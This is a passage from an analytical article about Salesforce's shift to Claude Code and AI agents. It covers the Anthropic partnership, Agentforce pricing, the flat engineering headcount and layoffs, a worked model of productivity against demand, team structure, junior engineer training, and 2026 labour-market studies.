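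The two companies also sell together. With its August results, Salesforce presented Claudeforce, a jointly developed interface that connects Claude to a business's Salesforce data, workflows and permissions. A sales manager could ask Claude which contracts are about to lapse and get an answer based only on records the manager is allowed to see. Anthropic is also a Salesforce customer, and Benioff said on Salesforce's May 2026 earnings call that Anthropic calls Slack its core operating system.

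Salesforce also sells its own agents, and evidence that agents are transforming its engineering would help it market them. Annual recurring revenue from Agentforce passed $1 billion in the spring and $1.5 billion by August, although the later figure includes two other products. Customers can pay $2 per conversation or buy credits, with which a standard action costs 10 cents. Salesforce therefore earns more when customers use more AI, even as it tries to reduce the amount it uses per task in its own work.

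Salesforce's message about tokens has been mixed for the same reason. An executive told Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, that customers wanted to talk about business results, such as sales conversions and support cases avoided. Yet on the May call Benioff celebrated "record token counts", with 28.6 trillion tokens processed to date. He also reported 3.8 billion of what Salesforce calls "agentic work units", or one for about every 7,500 tokens.

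Claude can also compete with Agentforce, since a business that has Claude update its sales records directly may not need a Salesforce agent to do so. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reports that Salesforce planned to require companies to register outside agents, as a step towards charging for their use. Benioff has also promised to open Salesforce's data and workflows to "every agent, model, and interface", according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q2 shines amid AI demand*. The two policies are compatible if Salesforce allows every agent to connect but charges for access.

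Salesforce wants to avoid depending on a single model provider, and these ties give it a commercial reason as well as a technical one. A customer that can move its work elsewhere has a better chance of negotiating a lower price. Krishnaprasad plans for Salesforce to own the "harness" around the model, which includes the rules for choosing a model, the skills and the methods for managing context. He acknowledged that the company was still learning how to do this.

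If Salesforce changed providers, some of the work should transfer easily, because another company's agent could read the CLAUDE.md files and most of the skills. Other parts are harder to move. An engineer who relies on Claude Code's agent teams, for example, would have to find or build an equivalent. The change would therefore probably disrupt the engineers furthest along Salesforce's maturity curve the most.

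## What the change means for engineering jobs at Salesforce

Salesforce stopped adding to its engineering staff more than a year before it made Claude Code its main tool. Benioff announced the decision in *Marc Benioff, Salesforce Founder* (2024), an episode of the podcast 20VC released on 9 December 2024. According to Martin's *Salesforce Will Hire No More Software Engineers in 2025, Says Marc Benioff* (2024), the company would hire no more software engineers in 2025 because AI had made its existing ones more productive. Benioff put the gain at more than 30% and credited Agentforce and other AI tools.

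He soon sounded less certain, saying on another podcast in early 2025 that Salesforce was "seriously debating" whether to hire anybody in engineering that year, according to ITPro's *‘Maybe we aren't going to hire anybody this year’*. By January 2026, he was describing his engineering headcount as "mostly flat" at about 15,000, ITPro reported.

The 30% figure is hard to reconcile with Salesforce's other figures from the time. According to those it reported for March 2025, CodeGenie saved each developer about two hours a month, or just over 1% of working time. Benioff may have been including gains from other tools, or measuring something other than time. The gain can't have come from the Claude Code roll-out, which happened more than a year later.

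Some news sites still combined Benioff's old statement about hiring "next year" with the 13-day migration. On 6 June 2026, Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year As Claude Code* presented the statement as a current plan and used the migration to support it. A reader would think that Benioff had just ruled out adding engineers in 2027 because of Claude Code.

On Salesforce's earnings call on 27 May 2026, CEO Marc Benioff said "we're not hiring more engineers" and that their number had stayed at around 15,000 for about two years, according to *As AI slashes white-collar jobs, Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says almost no* (Burleigh, 2026). He gave AI as the reason, and said the new coding agents had made an especially big difference that year. Salesforce was mostly expanding in sales, where he thought agents could qualify leads but not yet sell.

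Benioff does not think AI can replace the engineers he has. On the All-In podcast in May, he said they were moving into jobs overseeing agents because the models still needed human supervision, The American Bazaar reported. "We're not at that level yet of AI," he said, according to People Matters' *Salesforce to spend hundreds of millions on Anthropic tokens amid hiring freeze*.

AI is probably not the only reason Salesforce has kept its engineering headcount flat. The company laid off 10% of its staff in January 2023, after hiring too fast during the pandemic. A year later, managers were delaying new hires in product and technology, according to a leaked memo reported by Fortune (2024), although a spokesperson denied that there was a freeze. Benioff was already talking about "great margins" then, and in May 2026 he called the flat headcount "a key part of our margin story", according to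 CRN's *Salesforce Q1 FY2027 Earnings*. Salesforce might well have kept engineering headcount down without coding agents, though perhaps not for so long.

### Hiring and job cuts in 2026

Salesforce still hires engineers despite the "freeze," because it has to replace people who leave to keep its headcount flat. If 8% of 15,000 engineers leave in a year, for example, Salesforce needs to hire 1,200 to stay level. Tallapragada ended his May announcement by inviting people who wanted to join an "AI-native engineering team" to contact Salesforce. Over the summer, the company also recruited a Microsoft executive, Krishna Kumar Parthasarathy, as an executive vice president of engineering, according to GeekWire.

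In April, Benioff announced that Salesforce would also hire 1,000 graduates and interns to work on Agentforce and Headless 360, which lets outside AI agents use Salesforce's products directly. Semjonova, who writes for Salesforce Ben, noted that Salesforce had laid off nearly 1,000 people in early February, including some on Agentforce teams. *Salesforce Commits to Hiring 1,000 AI-Native Grads* (Salesforce, 2026) lists jobs in engineering, product, sales and other areas, but doesn't give a number for each. If half of the 1,000 were engineers, and half of those were interns who left after the summer, Salesforce would gain 250 junior engineers, less than 2% of its engineering workforce.

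Later rounds of job cuts reached engineering too. In June, Salesforce notified California of 86 cuts, which included some jobs in technology and product but spared the core Agentforce teams (Sunil, 2026, *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts*). In August it announced 133 more, 59 in Washington state and 74 in San Francisco. The Washington cuts were weighted towards engineering and included a senior vice president of software engineering (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*). *Salesforce Cuts Jobs Across Tableau, Trailhead, Community, and Events* (Semjonova, 2026) counts that round as the fourth of the year. Another followed in November, but Salesforce did not disclose its size (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Salesforce Lays Off Manager Whose Last Day Falls on Her 12th Work*).

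The June and August notices cover 219 jobs, not all of them in engineering. Even if they all were, the cuts would amount to 1.5% of 15,000 engineers, and a change of a few hundred wouldn't show in a figure as round as "about 15,000". Salesforce did not cite AI in the August filings, and Stan considers it unclear whether automation or ordinary restructuring caused the cuts. They are therefore weak evidence that agents are replacing engineers.

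### Whether more output means fewer engineers

If each engineer produces more, Salesforce needs fewer of them to build the same amount of software. But cheaper software may make more projects worth doing, in which case the company might not need fewer engineers overall.

Suppose a company has 100 engineers, each of whom costs $250,000 and builds ten features a year. A feature then costs $25,000, and the company builds the 1,000 features worth at least that much. With agents, each engineer builds 15 features a year and uses $20,000 of tokens, so the cost of a feature falls to $18,000.

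If nobody wants any other features, the company can build the same 1,000 with 67 engineers. But suppose customers also want 800 smaller improvements, such as the emailed sales report, each worth about $20,000 to the company. These would have lost money before but are now worth building, so the company wants 1,800 features and needs 120 engineers.

| | Before agents | With agents, fixed demand | With agents, growing demand |
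|---|---|---|---|
| Features per engineer | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Cost per feature | $25,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Features worth building | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Engineers needed | 100 | 67 | 120 |

The company needs as many engineers as before if demand is 1,500 features, fewer if demand is lower, and more if it is higher. In general, the number of engineers stays the same when demand grows at the same rate as output per engineer.

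Salesforce's staffing so far best fits the break-even case, in which it finds new work for its engineers about as fast as their output rises. It still said it had 15,000 engineers in September, and it hasn't expanded engineering. If demand for software had stayed fixed at its April 2025 level, Salesforce would need only about 8,400 engineers after a 79% rise in output per engineer, or about 12,100 after a 24% rise like that of Microsoft's early adopters.

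The flat headcount could have other explanations. The real productivity gain may be much smaller than the published figures, leaving few engineers to spare. Salesforce may also be waiting to see whether the gain lasts, since people who understand 25 years of its code would be hard to replace if the agents performed worse than expected. A year or two of flat headcount doesn't rule out later cuts.

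Customer support at Salesforce looks much more like the fixed-demand example. Benioff said in August 2025 that the company had cut its support workforce from 9,000 to 5,000, according to Fortune (2026). Customers don't have more problems just because answers are cheaper, but most would probably like a few more features.

A flat headcount can still mean lost jobs, because Salesforce might otherwise have hired more people. Layoff notices don't cover those jobs. Salesforce's revenue was 13% higher in the quarter to October than a year earlier, partly because it acquired Informatica. If engineering had grown by only 4% a year for two years, Salesforce would have about 1,200 more engineers. At $250,000 each, they would cost roughly the $300 million that Benioff expected to spend on Anthropic's models in 2026.

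### Smaller teams and less certain roles

The engineers who remain spend less of their time writing code. Tallapragada wrote in May that their most important skill was now knowing how to structure a problem for agents, when to delegate, and when to stay involved. He also expected the teams around them to change, but was much less sure how.

Salesforce has traditionally organised its work around scrum teams, small groups that plan and deliver software in short cycles. Besides engineers, a scrum team usually includes someone who decides what to build, and often a designer. Tallapragada reported that Salesforce was trying units of one or three people instead, which he called "early experiments", but he gave no results. He also asked whether the same arrangement would suit both the company's products and underlying layers such as security.

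Tiny teams are attractive because their members spend less time coordinating. Eight people form 28 pairs who may need to keep each other informed, while three people form only three. If agents can build the parts of the emailed sales report in parallel, one engineer might deliver all of it without any planning meetings.

But Salesforce has required a human reviewer for every pull request, so a one-person unit has to borrow a reviewer from another team, and that person may know little about the feature. Work also stops when the unit's only member is ill. Three people can cover for each other and review each other's work while keeping most of the savings in coordination, so three looks like the safer choice for anything customers rely on. Even three may be too few for the security layer, where one mistake could affect every product.

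Tallapragada also left open how the roles of designers and product managers will change. Product managers decide what a feature should do. Suppose a product manager can settle the details of ten features a month. If agents let the engineers build 15, the other five have to wait for the product manager, unless the engineers make more of these decisions themselves. So faster coding could make product managers more valuable, or it could merge their job with the engineers'.

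There are some signs that roles are merging. Liz Awad, a senior product manager, says in Salesforce's graduate recruitment post that the boundaries of her role "are blurring" and that she now builds with her engineers and designers instead of handing them requirements. This is one employee's account in a post meant to attract applicants, so it is weak evidence of how common the change is.

Tallapragada will not be the one to settle these questions. Stan reported in August that he was leaving Salesforce after 14 years.

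### How juniors become seniors

Tallapragada asked how junior engineers would become senior ones if AI did much of the entry-level work, and admitted that Salesforce had no clear answer.

A team might once have given a bug like the one in the monthly sales report to a new engineer. Fixing it by hand might have taken a day, but the engineer would have learned how reports work. With an agent, the same engineer can approve a correct fix in ten minutes and learn almost nothing. Yet engineers need that knowledge to direct agents well, because somebody has to notice when a plausible fix is wrong.

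Salesforce's experience with Cursor is more encouraging. Junior engineers were the first to adopt it, according to Cursor's customer story. Many had started their careers during the pandemic, without senior colleagues beside them to explain the code. Appajodu said the tool helped them understand existing code and contribute more effectively. Senior engineers first used it for tedious tasks.

This is a vendor's account with no measurements, but it is plausible, because an engineer can ask an AI tool the same basic question five times, at any hour, without embarrassment. But the juniors in that account were using AI to understand code that they then worked on themselves. When an agent finds the bug, fixes it and tests the fix, a junior engineer has to choose to stop and learn, probably with a deadline approaching. Salesforce could make time for learning by having juniors predict the cause of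 a bug before they see the agent's answer, or by keeping some bugs for them to fix by hand.

A company could hire too few junior engineers for years without noticing. Suppose it has 1,000 senior engineers, 80 of whom leave each year, and replaces them by promoting 80 juniors who joined six years earlier. If it halves its junior hiring from 2026, the number of senior engineers doesn't change until 2032. From then on it is short of 40 promotions a year, and after five years it has 200 fewer senior engineers than it needs. The shortage may not matter if agents need much less supervision by then, but nobody can know that in 2026.

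The company could hire senior engineers from elsewhere, but only if other companies have kept training them. Each company saves money by leaving the training to its competitors, but if they all do this, they all run short of senior engineers. Salesforce's graduate programme counts in its favour if a reasonable share of the 1,000 get permanent engineering jobs with work they can learn from.

### What labour-market studies find

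Research from 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether AI is reducing young people's employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen.

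Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). That points to a weak job market for young people in general. The studies cover different countries and measure different things, so they could all be right, but the French and Canadian results disagree about how much exposure to AI matters.

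Job postings for software engineers don't settle the question either. Burleigh cites an analysis of the job site Indeed that found postings fell 49% between early 2020 and early 2025, mostly before coding agents were widely used. A 2026 analysis found that postings had risen 11% in a year, even as agents spread.

The French pattern is the closest to what Salesforce has reported: the total number of engineers is steady, but there could still be fewer openings for beginners. To show whether this has happened, Salesforce would need to publish how many of its 15,000 engineers had less than three years' experience in 2024 and how many do now.
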